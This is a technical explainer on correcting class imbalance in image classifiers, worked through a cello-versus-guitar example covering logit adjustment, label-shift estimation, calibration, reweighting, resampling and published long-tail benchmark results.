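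Imbalance can still be the cause when the errors are concentrated in one group of images, such as cellos without a bow. If lowering the threshold for "cello" gives most of these images the right label, the missing bow weakened the evidence and the model's learned prior in favor of guitars produced the error.

### Tracing errors to training images

Training-data attribution estimates which training photographs influenced a particular answer. A common estimate of how the loss on a test photograph would change if developers removed one training photograph and retrained is

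change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

Here n is the number of training photographs, g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss on the test and training photographs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative result means removing the training photograph would lower the loss on the test photograph, so training on it moved the network towards the wrong answer.

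*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* combines this idea with slice discovery. The method groups test images that the same training images influenced in similar ways, on the principle that errors in one group should share a cause. It outperformed earlier slice discovery methods on two benchmarks.

When a cello is labelled "guitar", the training photographs that contributed most to the error could help distinguish between several possible causes. If they are cellos in the guitar folder, the labels are probably the cause. If they are guitars on the same stage as the cello, the background is a more likely cause. If the prior is the cause, the contribution should be spread across hundreds of guitar photographs, because each one raises the guitar score slightly.

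The estimate is least certain for large networks. It assumes that training ended exactly at a minimum of the loss and that removing one photograph would barely change the weights, but both assumptions may be false. The matrix H also has a row for every weight in the network, so software has to approximate it.

To check an attribution, developers can remove the 20 guitar photographs that seem most harmful, retrain several times, and compare the results with networks trained after removing 20 guitar photographs at random. If the probability of "cello" for the misclassified photograph rises no more than it does after the random removals, they haven't found the cause.

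## Correcting the decision without retraining

If a threshold sweep shows that the prior causes most of the missed cellos, developers can recover many of them by correcting the trained network's scores, without changing its weights. The standard method is post-hoc logit adjustment.

### Replacing the training prior

By Bayes' rule, each logit contains the logarithm of the class's training prior, so subtracting that logarithm removes the prior. Adding another logarithm puts in the class frequencies of the collection where people will use the classifier:

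adjusted logit = logit − ln(class share in training) + ln(class share in use)

Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 2.0 for guitar and 0.5 for cello, which gives a cello probability of 18%. Guitars make up 10/11 of the training images and cellos 1/11, and the logarithms of these shares are −0.10 and −2.40. Subtracting each logarithm from its logit gives 2.10 for guitar and 2.90 for cello. The cello probability is now 69%, which is correct for a collection with equal numbers of the two instruments.

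If guitars are twice as common as cellos where the classifier is used, the logarithms of the new shares are −0.41 and −1.10. Adding them gives logits of 1.69 and 1.80, and a cello probability of 53%. In an archive with three cellos for every guitar, the cello probability is 87%. The best label changes from "guitar" in the first case to "cello" in the others, although the photograph and the network stay the same.

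*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* notes that, with two labels, adjusting the logits is equivalent to moving the threshold. Developers could keep the original probabilities and answer "cello" when its probability is above 9.1% for equal numbers of cellos and guitars, above 16.7% for two guitars per cello, or above 3.2% for three cellos per guitar.

With more labels, one threshold is not enough. Suppose the training set also had 300 violins, and a photograph gets logits of 2.0 for guitar, 1.5 for violin and 0.5 for cello. Subtracting the logarithm of each label's prior gives 2.34, 3.04 and 3.14, which reverses the ranking.

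Menon and colleagues tested the subtraction on four long-tailed image datasets without changing the networks. Balanced error, which is 100% minus balanced accuracy, fell from 27.2% to 22.6% on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, and by between 3 and 5 points on the other three datasets.

An alternative is to divide each logit by the length of the class's weight vector, since common classes often have longer vectors. Menon and colleagues found that the lengths followed the class frequencies when the network was trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a common training algorithm, but not when it was trained with Adam, another common one. Division also can't change a logit's sign, so a cello logit of −0.5 can never exceed a guitar logit of 1.0. Even so, with the best settings for each method, the gap was less than a point on every dataset tested except CIFAR-10,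 where logit adjustment was ahead by 2.4 points. Division was slightly better on ImageNet-LT.

### Unequal costs

The adjusted probabilities still don't take account of how much each mistake matters. Suppose missing a cello costs four times as much as labelling a guitar "cello". If p is the probability that a photograph shows a cello, answering "guitar" has an average cost of 4p and answering "cello" has an average cost of 1 − p. "Cello" is the cheaper answer when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%. In general, the threshold is

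cost of a false cello / (cost of a false cello + cost of a missed cello)

This p must be the probability for the collection being classified. Where guitars are ten times as common as cellos, the photograph with logits of 2.0 and 0.5 has a cello probability of 18%, which is just below the threshold, so the answer is still "guitar". Where guitars are twice as common, its cello probability is 53%, far above the threshold.

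People can rarely say exactly how much worse one mistake is than the other, but a rough figure is often enough. If missing a cello were six times as bad as the other mistake instead of four times, the threshold would fall only from 20% to 14%.

### The price in precision

Finding more cellos this way means labelling more guitars "cello". The model with two overlapping curves at a distance of d = 2 shows how many. For a collection of 1,000 guitars and 100 cellos, it gives:

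| Threshold for "cello" | Cellos found | Guitars labelled "cello" | Precision of "cello" | Total cost if a miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 16 | 74% | 240 |
| 20% | 71 | 72 | 49% | 190 |
| 9.1% | 84 | 159 | 35% | 222 |

A threshold of 9.1% gives the best balanced accuracy but lowers precision from 74% to 35%, so about two out of three photographs that the classifier labels "cello" show guitars. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% adds about two false cellos for each extra cello found. Lowering it further to 9.1% adds more than six false cellos for each extra one found, which isn't worth it if missing a cello is only four times as bad as calling a guitar a cello.

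Balanced accuracy is therefore a questionable target for a collection that really has ten guitars per cello. Choosing the threshold that maximises it means treating a missed cello as ten times as bad as a guitar labelled "cello". That could be reasonable if a person checks every photograph labelled "cello", since checking 243 photographs to find 84 cellos is much quicker than checking all 1,100. It would be a poor choice for a website that publishes the labels unchecked.

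### Estimating the class frequencies in use

Developers often don't know how common cellos are in a new collection. The simplest way to find out is to label a random sample. If 150 of 300 sampled photographs show cellos, the 95% confidence interval for their share is 44% to 56%. If nobody can label a sample, developers can estimate the share from the classifier's output, provided that the frequencies of the instruments have changed but their appearance has not (label shift).

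Counting the classifier's labels gives a biased estimate of how common each class is. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. If it labels 5% of patients positive one January, the true rate may well be even higher, because the classifier still has the old prior and labels too few patients positive.

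Their method corrects the count using the confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier answers "cello" only when a bow is visible. On test photographs, it finds 70% of the cellos and mislabels 0.2% of the guitars. If it then labels 35.1% of a new collection "cello", the true share of cellos, q, must satisfy

0.351 = 0.70 × q + 0.002 × (1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.349/0.698, or 50%. With more labels, each label has its own equation, and developers solve the equations together by inverting the confusion matrix. The 70% recall is an estimate. If it was measured on 100 test cellos, its 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 78%, so q could be anywhere from 45% to 58%.

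Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe another method, which uses the network's probabilities instead of its labels:

1. Start with the training priors as the estimate for the new collection.
2. Adjust the probabilities of every new photograph to the current estimate.
3. Average the adjusted cello probabilities over the whole collection, and use the result as the new estimate.
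4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the bow example, a network trained on 1,000 guitars and 100 cellos would give photographs with a bow a 97% probability of being a cello, and those without a bow 3%. Successive estimates of the share of cellos start at 9%, rise to 36%, 44%, 48% and 49%, and settle at 50%, the same answer as before.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, using networks trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the first class made up 10% of the test data, iterated re-estimation estimated its share at 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. Adjusting with the true share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. Adjusting with these rough estimates still achieved most of that gain, with accuracies of 93.6% and 93.1% respectively.

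An adjustment can also do harm if the frequencies haven't changed, because the estimated frequencies will contain some error. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the classifier only after a statistical test has found a shift. In an experiment by Saerens and colleagues, such a test detected the change in all ten runs at every altered frequency and raised no false alarms in the ten runs where the frequencies hadn't changed.

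### When the estimates fail

Both methods give wrong answers if the instruments look different in the new collection. Suppose half of the new photographs show cellos, but many cellists are plucking the strings, so a bow is visible in only 35% of the cello photographs instead of 70%. The classifier labels 17.6% of the collection "cello", and both methods estimate that only 25% of it shows cellos. The adjustment then favours "guitar" too much, when cellos are already harder to recognise in this collection.

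Comparing the network's features on the old and new images gives a partial check on whether only the class frequencies have changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training images by the estimated change in class frequencies, then testing whether their features have the same distribution as those of the new images. If the distributions still differ clearly, something else has changed too. The new collection might contain violas, for instance, and neither method can estimate the share of a class that was missing from training.

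A classifier that barely separates the instruments may never predict "cello", in which case the confusion matrix has no inverse and the calculation fails. Lipton and colleagues propose using average predicted probabilities instead of predicted labels, which works as long as the average cello probability is higher for cellos than for guitars.

If the classifier rarely outputs "cello", the calculation works but magnifies small errors. In the two-curve model with d = 1, an error of one percentage point in the share of photographs labelled "cello" changes the estimated share of cellos by 30 points. The estimate can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. Iterated re-estimation fails less visibly. If the network gives every photograph a cello probability of 9.1%, the average is also 9.1%, so the estimate stays at the training prior whatever the collection contains.

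### Why the probabilities need to be calibrated

Subtracting the logarithm of the prior gives the right answer only if the gap between the logits equals the true log-odds. Large networks are often overconfident, which makes the gap too wide. Suppose the true gap for a photograph is −1.5 but the network gives −3.0. Adding ln 10, or 2.3, leaves a gap of −0.7 and a cello probability of 33%, so the label stays "guitar". With the true gap, the correction would have given a cello probability of 69%.

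Temperature scaling, a common remedy, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which developers choose to minimise cross-entropy on photographs not used in training. A temperature of 2 would restore the gap of −1.5 here. Menon and colleagues get the same labels by leaving the logits alone and multiplying the logarithm of the prior by an adjustable factor. On CIFAR-10, the best factor lowered balanced error from 22.6% to 19.1%. On the other datasets, it changed the error by less than half a point, so poorly scaled logits were not a large part of the problem there.

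A single temperature can't correct a network that systematically gives one class too much probability. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) therefore also adds a constant to each class's logit. In its comparison of ways to estimate changed class frequencies, iterated re-estimation usually did worse than the confusion-matrix methods when the probabilities were uncalibrated, but better when the constants were added.

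In one CIFAR-10 test with large shifts, its median squared error fell from 0.0080 to 0.0002, while the error of the better confusion-matrix methods stayed at about 0.0009. On photographs of retinas, where the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, the adjustment raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points with uncalibrated probabilities and by 4.6 with calibrated ones. Alexandari and colleagues warn that combining a confusion-matrix estimate with uncalibrated probabilities can lower accuracy.

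*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a method that needs only the most probable label to be right, not the exact probabilities. It first counts the labels of the most confident predictions, then works through the rest in order of confidence, updating the estimated class frequencies after each image. It was more accurate than iterated re-estimation on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But it assumes that the network is confident and correct on most images, which may not be true of a class with only 100 training photographs.

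Ensembles, which combine several networks, provide some evidence that calibration matters. In *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) trained three classifiers for different class mixes, from one that favours common classes to one that favours rare ones, and averaged their logits. They proved that the classifiers' biases cancel if the classifiers are calibrated. To improve calibration, they used mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels without changing the overall class frequencies.

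On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, mixup lowered the ensemble's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.6% to 4.9% and raised its balanced accuracy from 49.2% to 52.0%. But mixup also raised the accuracy of an ordinary, unadjusted network by 2 points, so better calibration probably explains only part of the ensemble's gain.

Knowing the class mix in use helped the same ensemble. On a test set that reversed the training imbalance, the class rarest in training appeared 50 times as often as the class most common in training. Adding the logarithms of the true test frequencies raised accuracy there from 36.1% to 46.1%.

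### Subtracting the prior the network learned

Networks often favour common classes more than the class counts justify. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the counts with a learned prior, the network's average probability for each class over the training images, and subtracts that instead. If the average for "cello" were 6%, below its 9.1% share of the training images, removing this prior would raise the example photograph's cello probability to 78%, compared with 69% using the counts.

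The gain was largest where the imbalance was most severe. These are Bhat and colleagues' results for balanced accuracy:

| Dataset and imbalance ratio | No adjustment | Class counts | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 to 1 | 77.0% | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 to 1 | 91.9% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 to 1 | 43.4% | 48.7% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 to 1 | 64.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% |

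The learned prior added at most 0.2 points at a ratio of ten to one, the same as that of guitars to cellos here, so the counts are probably good enough. The average over training images could also mislead on a training set this small. A network that has memorised all 1,100 photographs gives each a cello probability near 0 or 1, so the average matches the counts however the network treats new images. Alexandari and colleagues avoid this by averaging over validation images.

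*Neural Prior Estimation* (Yavari and Moallem, 2026) trains a small extra module to estimate the prior from the network's features. Using this estimate worked about as well as using the class counts, but the module tended to overestimate the prior of classes whose features vary widely. Subtracting too large a prior would lower a class's score too much, so the correction would help cellos less if their photographs were especially varied.

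The class counts can be a very poor estimate of the network's prior when something else in training has changed it. In *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied training images that each came with several possible labels. Correcting for the true class frequencies during training made the network favour rare classes too much, and a prior estimated from the network's own output worked better. Similarly, a network trained on batches with equal numbers of guitars and cellos has little prior left to remove, so subtracting the ten-to-one prior would make it label far too many guitars "cello".

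### What the adjustment can't change

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) points out that post-hoc adjustment moves the decision boundary but doesn't change the learned features. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) adds that such methods apply the same correction to every image in a collection.

If the training photographs contained no electric cellos, the network might give a photograph of one a gap of −6. Removing the prior would raise its cello probability from 0.2% to 2.4%, so the answer would still be "guitar". In the two-curve model with d = 2, a threshold low enough to change that answer would also label about 80% of guitars "cello".

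On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the best adjustment in Menon and colleagues' tests raised balanced accuracy from 72.8% to 80.9%. A similar network trained on the full, balanced dataset reached 92.7%, so the adjustment made up roughly two fifths of the difference.

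## Retraining with the imbalance corrected

Retraining the network can achieve more than adjusting its scores, because it can also change the features. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) surveys work up to mid-2021 and divides the methods into those that rebalance the classes, those that add information about rare classes, and those that change the network or the stages of its training. Most of the methods below rebalance the classes by changing which photographs the network sees, how much each one counts, or how far the right label's score must exceed the others.

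The 120 photographs that show only an upright brown body are a good test for each method. Forty of them are of cellos, so ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each photograph a 33% probability of being a cello. For a collection with equal numbers of the two instruments, the correct probability is 83%.

### Repeating cellos or dropping guitars

Oversampling draws the rare class more often. To balance the example set, the software draws each cello photograph ten times as often as each guitar photograph, so a batch of 128 contains about 64 cellos instead of 12. Among the photographs of upright brown bodies, the 40 cellos then count as 400, against 80 guitars. The loss for these photographs is lowest at a cello probability of 400/480, or 83%, so the label changes to "cello".

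Undersampling reaches the same figure by dropping 900 of the guitars, which leaves about 8 guitars and 40 cellos in that group. It makes training faster but throws away most of the evidence about what guitars look like. Drawing a new set of 100 guitars for each pass avoids much of that loss. A milder option is to draw each class in proportion to the square root of its size, which gives batches with about 24% cellos.

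Balanced batches also prevent the early drop in cello recall caused by the larger gradient from the guitar photographs. But oversampling repeats photographs without adding variety, which makes them easier for the network to memorise. After 100 passes with full oversampling, it has processed each cello photograph about 1,000 times. Wrong labels are repeated too, so one guitar photograph in the cello folder counts ten times.

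The best-known controlled comparison is *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, by Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2018). They created imbalances of known size in three standard image datasets and compared several corrections. Oversampling did best in almost every setting, especially when it removed the imbalance completely. It didn't make the networks overfit, as it can with some older kinds of classifier. Their main measure was AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a shift in the cut-off can't explain the gain. The study predates most of the losses and two-stage methods in use today, so its ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

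SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, creates new examples instead of repeating old ones. It takes a cello, picks one of the cellos most similar to it, and places a new point at random on the line between them:

new example = cello + g × (neighbour − cello), with g between 0 and 1

If the first cello has the values 0.9 and 0.2 on two features, its neighbour has 0.5 and 0.8, and g is 0.25, the new example has 0.8 and 0.35. To balance the example set, SMOTE would create nine new examples for each cello.

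SMOTE suits tables of measurements better than photographs. Blending the pixels of two cello pictures produces something like a double exposure, so blending their features makes more sense. Even then, every new example lies between two existing ones, so if the training set has no electric cellos, SMOTE is unlikely to produce a realistic one. A new example can also land among the guitars, particularly if one of the two cellos looks a lot like a guitar.

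### Giving cellos more weight in the loss

Developers can leave the batches alone and multiply the loss on each photograph by a class weight instead. The classic choice is 1 divided by the class's share of the training set:

weighted loss = −(1 / class share) × ln(probability of the correct label)

Each cello has a weight of 11 and each guitar a weight of 1.1, so the two classes contribute equally to the average loss. The cello probability that minimizes the loss for the upright brown bodies is again 83%. However, a batch of 128 still contains only about 12 cellos, each with ten times the influence of a guitar, so one unusual cello photograph can change the model's parameters a lot.

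Cui and colleagues (2019) made these weights less extreme in their class-balanced loss, reasoning that each additional image of a class adds less new information. They replace the count n with an "effective number", (1 − b^n)/(1 − b), where b is a constant slightly below 1. With b = 0.999, the 1,000 guitars count as 632 and the 100 cellos as 95, so a cello gets 6.6 times the weight of a guitar instead of 10 times.

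Focal loss gives more weight to photographs that the network classifies poorly, regardless of class size. It multiplies each photograph's cross-entropy by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. (The exponent can vary, but 2 is common.) A photograph with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

Focal loss gives more weight to difficult photographs, which does little for the cellos because many of those photographs show guitars. For photographs of upright brown bodies, focal loss is lowest when the classifier gives "cello" a probability of about 44%, so it still answers "guitar". *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, a revised version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, reports an average recall on ImageNet-LT of 43.6% with focal loss, against 44.9% with ordinary training.

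Some newer weights depend on both class size and difficulty. *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning* (Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight (e − f)^(0.75 − p) when p is below 0.75, where f is the class's share of the training images. When p = 0.1, a cello gets a weight of 1.87 and a guitar 1.47, a small difference for a ten-to-one imbalance. On iNaturalist, f has almost no effect because no class has more than about 0.2% of the images.

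The paper reports that the weights raised accuracy on iNaturalist from 61.7% to 64.9%. But its results for common, medium and rare classes imply an overall accuracy of about 62.5%, and another table gives 62.9%. The true gain is probably closer to one percentage point than to three.

### Why loss weights can stop working

A class weight changes the best answer for photographs that the network can't tell apart. But a large network can often fit every training photograph perfectly, including the ambiguous ones, and the weights then have much less influence.

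Let g be the correct logit minus the other logit. When g is large, the cross-entropy is about e^(−g). Multiplying this by 10 gives e^(−(g − 2.3)), so weighting cellos by 10 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from their g. For the losses to balance, the cello nearest the boundary needs a g 2.3 larger than the nearest guitar's.

Suppose those two leads are 5.3 for the cello and 3 for the guitar. If the score changes evenly between the two photographs, the boundary lies 36% of the way from the guitar to the cello, so more than half of the range between them is classified as cello. But training keeps increasing both leads, because that lowers the loss. Once the leads are 32.3 and 30, the boundary is 48% of the way across, almost where it would be without weights.

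Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images that the networks labelled "dog". On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about as many as when only the random starting point differed (78%).

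In another experiment, closer to the cello case, they removed images of one class and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. The networks still favoured the class with more images, so the weights did not undo the effect of removing images.

But the effect doesn't always fade. In the same study, weighting still mattered after 1,000 passes in a ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the features within each batch. A penalty on large network weights also preserved some of the effect, probably because it stops the gaps from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't preserve it. Many networks also finish training long before the effect disappears. BERT usually trains for three or four passes on a new task, but its most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 to settle in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

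Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading mathematically, based on how gradient descent widens the gaps. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training stops after a limited number of steps, weights can still improve results on new data by affecting the gaps and by bringing the training mix closer to the mix in use. So loss weights can work, but a weight of ten doesn't guarantee a tenfold correction, because the strength of the effect depends on settings unrelated to class sizes, such as the length of training.

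### Requiring a larger lead for cellos

Training-time logit adjustment puts the correction inside the softmax. During training, the software adds the logarithm of each class's image count to its logit before calculating the probabilities:

training score = logit + ln(number of training images)

This adds 6.91 to the guitar score and 4.61 to the cello score, giving guitar a lead of 2.30. The first photograph of the cellist had logits of 3.2 for cello and 1.0 for guitar, which ordinarily gives a cello probability of 90% and a loss of 0.105. With the additions, the scores are 7.81 for cello and 7.91 for guitar, the cello probability falls to 47%, and the loss rises to 0.75. To get back to 90%, the cello logit must be 4.5 above the guitar logit instead of 2.2. A guitar photograph gets a guitar probability of 90% even when its guitar logit is 0.1 below its cello logit.

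When the classifier is in use, the software leaves the additions out. For the upright brown bodies, the training probability settles at 33%, as before. That figure includes a handicap of 2.30 from the additions, so the logits without them give 83%. Subtracting the prior afterwards as well would correct the imbalance twice and raise the probability to 98%, so Menon and colleagues warn against combining the two methods.

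*Balanced Meta-Softmax* (2020) derived the same loss in a different way and called it Balanced Softmax. This loss differs from class weights mainly on photographs that the network gets badly wrong. A weight of 11 multiplies the influence of a misread cello by 11, while logit adjustment only brings it closer to the normal maximum. Mislabelled photographs therefore do less damage with logit adjustment.

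A fixed handicap also matters less as the gaps widen. Logit adjustment acts much like a weight of ten on a cello that the network already fits well, but it also cuts the influence of a well-fitted guitar to a tenth. The nearest cello therefore needs a lead 4.6 larger than the nearest guitar's. This is twice the difference that class weights produce, so the correction should fade more slowly than theirs.

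Menon and colleagues prove that weights and logit adjustment belong to one family of losses. With unlimited data, every loss in the family leads to the classifier with the best balanced accuracy. Developers can also combine the two, for instance by giving cellos 3.2 times the weight of guitars and lowering the cello logit by 1.15 during training.

On four long-tailed datasets, adjusting the logits during training gave a balanced error only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points lower than adjusting them afterwards at the same strength. On CIFAR-10, the post-hoc adjustment did better once its strength was tuned, with an error of 19.1% against 22.3%. Retraining with adjusted logits is therefore hard to justify if the post-hoc correction already works well.

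LDAM, an earlier loss by Cao and colleagues (2019), requires a fixed margin for each class, larger for rare ones. The margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class size, so a cello needs a margin 1.78 times as large as a guitar's. LDAM isn't a member of the family, and even unlimited data wouldn't guarantee that it reaches the best balanced accuracy. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, LDAM raised average recall on ImageNet-LT from 44.9% to 50.7%, but lowered it on iNaturalist from 64.7% to 60.8% and on Places-LT, a set of scenes, from 22.7% to 21.2%.

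### How strong the adjustment should be

Bayes' rule implies that the software should add the logarithm of the count without scaling it. But that argument assumes unlimited data, and networks trained on limited data often favour common classes more than their frequency justifies. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* therefore multiplies the logarithm by an adjustable strength, where 0 gives ordinary training and 1 gives Balanced Softmax. For the cello, a strength of 1.3 would raise the handicap from 2.30 to 2.99.

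A strength of 1 wasn't the best on most of the datasets tested. On Places-LT, average recall was highest at 1.3. Going from 1.1 to 1.6 raised tail recall from 20.4% to 29.4% and lowered head recall from 35.5% to 31.2%, so beyond 1.3 the losses on common classes outweighed the gains on rare ones. Compared with a strength of 1, the selected values improved average recall as follows:

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Strength 1 | Selected strength |
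|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Places-LT | 996 | 29.4% | 30.1% |

These are averages of five runs. The comparison of strengths on Places-LT used recall on the test images, so part of the gain there may be luck. At a ratio of ten to one the gains are tiny, and with only 100 cellos there are few photographs to spare for choosing the strength, so a strength of 1 is a reasonable default for the example.

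### Refitting only the last layer

Balancing the whole of training can harm the features, because a network that sees the same few cellos repeatedly sees fewer different photographs overall. Kang and colleagues (2020) avoided this by dividing training into two stages, a method they called classifier retraining, or cRT:

1. Train the whole network on all the photographs in their natural proportions.
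2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Retrain the last layer on batches with equal numbers of each class.

The first stage learns features using all 1,000 guitars, and the second stage uses balanced batches to set the boundary between the labels. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so with two labels the second stage changes only 4,096 weights, plus the biases. The second stage is quick, but it can't add a feature that the first stage failed to learn.

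Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, combined the two approaches. They trained the whole network with Balanced Softmax, then retrained the last layer with the same loss on balanced batches. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, this second stage raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 19.9% to 25.1% and lowered it on the most common ones from 61.9% to 57.2%. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 40.7% to 41.1%.

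Accuracy on the rarest classes rose on all four datasets tested, including by 6.9 points on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 on Places-LT, although overall accuracy fell on ImageNet-LT. On the two large datasets, the second stage took 7% to 9% as long as the first. The gain on the rarest classes can be unpredictable: in three runs on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 200, it was 5, 16 and 21 points.

This method corrects for the prior twice in its second stage, once through the balanced batches and once through the logarithms in the loss. If the last layer fully minimised that loss, it would give the upright brown bodies a cello probability of 98%, which is too high even for a balanced collection. The extra correction may help because the first one is too weak in a network that fits its training images closely. That would also fit the finding that strengths above 1 often work better. But the extra correction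 could make the network call many guitars cellos, so developers should check guitar recall before using the method.

Terven and colleagues also tried adding SMOTE-like artificial points in the second stage, placing each one near the boundary between an image's own class and the class most easily confused with it. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy on the rarest classes was about four percentage points lower than with the simpler method. Rare classes are often most easily confused with common ones, so the artificial points lay close to common classes and moved the boundary in the wrong direction. Artificial points between a doubtful cello and the nearest guitars could cause the same problem.

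### Results for common and rare classes

The most useful comparison comes from *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, because it ran most of the methods itself with one network and one set of training settings. These are its recalls for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT:

| Method | Head | Medium | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 38.1% | 8.8% | 44.9% |
| Classifier retraining (cRT) | 61.9% | 45.9% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
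| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 61.4% | 47.6% | 28.2% | 50.3% |
| LDAM | 64.4% | 46.9% | 25.6% | 50.7% |
| Balanced Softmax | 62.1% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Balanced Softmax, selected strength | 61.1% | 49.2% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| ProCo with selected strength | 65.3% | 55.4% | 41.3% | 57.3% |

The five corrections between the first and last rows are within about two points of each other on average. They roughly triple tail recall and cost up to five points on the head classes. ProCo adds contrastive learning, which trains the network to give images of the same class similar features and images of different classes dissimilar ones. It gained almost six more points and left head recall nearly unchanged, which suggests that better features matter more than the choice of correction. (It also used a different training schedule, so the comparison isn't exact.)

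ImageNet-LT is far more unbalanced than the cello example. In *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2025) include a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest, which has 50. Their method, MORE, splits the network's weights into a general part and a small part that training steers towards rare classes. The two parts are merged after training, so the finished network is no larger.

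| Method, CIFAR-100 at 10 to 1 | Common | Medium | Rare | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.3% | 62.1% | 44.5% | 61.4% |
| Class-balanced weights | 66.1% | 63.5% | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Logit adjustment | 69.9% | 62.8% | 57.4% | 63.7% |
| Logit adjustment with MORE | 70.9% | 64.4% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| ProCo | 71.3% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 65.0% |
| ProCo with MORE | 72.2% | 64.4% | 60.2% | 65.9% |

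At this ratio, logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare classes by 13 points and overall accuracy by only 2.3. The more elaborate methods added another point or two, but training took 21 minutes with MORE added and 64 with ProCo, compared with 14 for logit adjustment alone.

Class weights did fairly well here but poorly at a ratio of 100, where they raised accuracy on rare classes only from 9.2% to 11.9%. Logit adjustment raised it to 31.9%. The fading effect could be one reason, although Luo and colleagues didn't test that.

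Results from different papers are hard to compare. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, Luo and colleagues report 44.1% accuracy for a ResNet-32 with ordinary training. Terven and colleagues report 37.3% for the same design with ordinary training and 41.1% with their best method, which is still lower than Luo and colleagues' result without correction.

Shinde and colleagues use a loss that penalises classes the network predicts often and confidently. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, it averaged 79.8% accuracy over five runs, against 71.3% for ordinary training. Their main tables instead give the best run, 80.2%, and take the competing results from other papers. They list Balanced Softmax at 41.8% on ImageNet-LT, whereas *Generalised Balanced Softmax* measured it at 51.1%. They also don't report results for rare classes separately, so a reader can't tell how much of the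 gain came from those classes.

### Objections to rebalancing

*Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) raised an objection that differences this large between baselines support. It showed that tuning the ordinary parts of training could match the best specialised methods. Those parts were the batch size, the data augmentation, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below 100%. A special loss that beats a carelessly tuned network may therefore offer very little improvement over a well-tuned one.

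Tuning helps the network detect evidence it would otherwise miss, such as a faint f-hole, so fewer photographs remain doubtful. It can't change the best guess for photographs that are truly ambiguous. A fair test of any special method compares it with a well-tuned ordinary network whose threshold has been adjusted.

The other main objection is that correcting the imbalance can distort probabilities. In a collection with ten guitars per cello, every method here that raises the estimated chance of a cello from 33% to 83% for upright brown bodies overstates it. Balancing the data inflated estimated cancer risks in the same way in the study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues. This may not matter for a program that only returns labels, but it could do serious harm if a doctor deciding whether to operate is told that a risk is 83% when it is really 33%.

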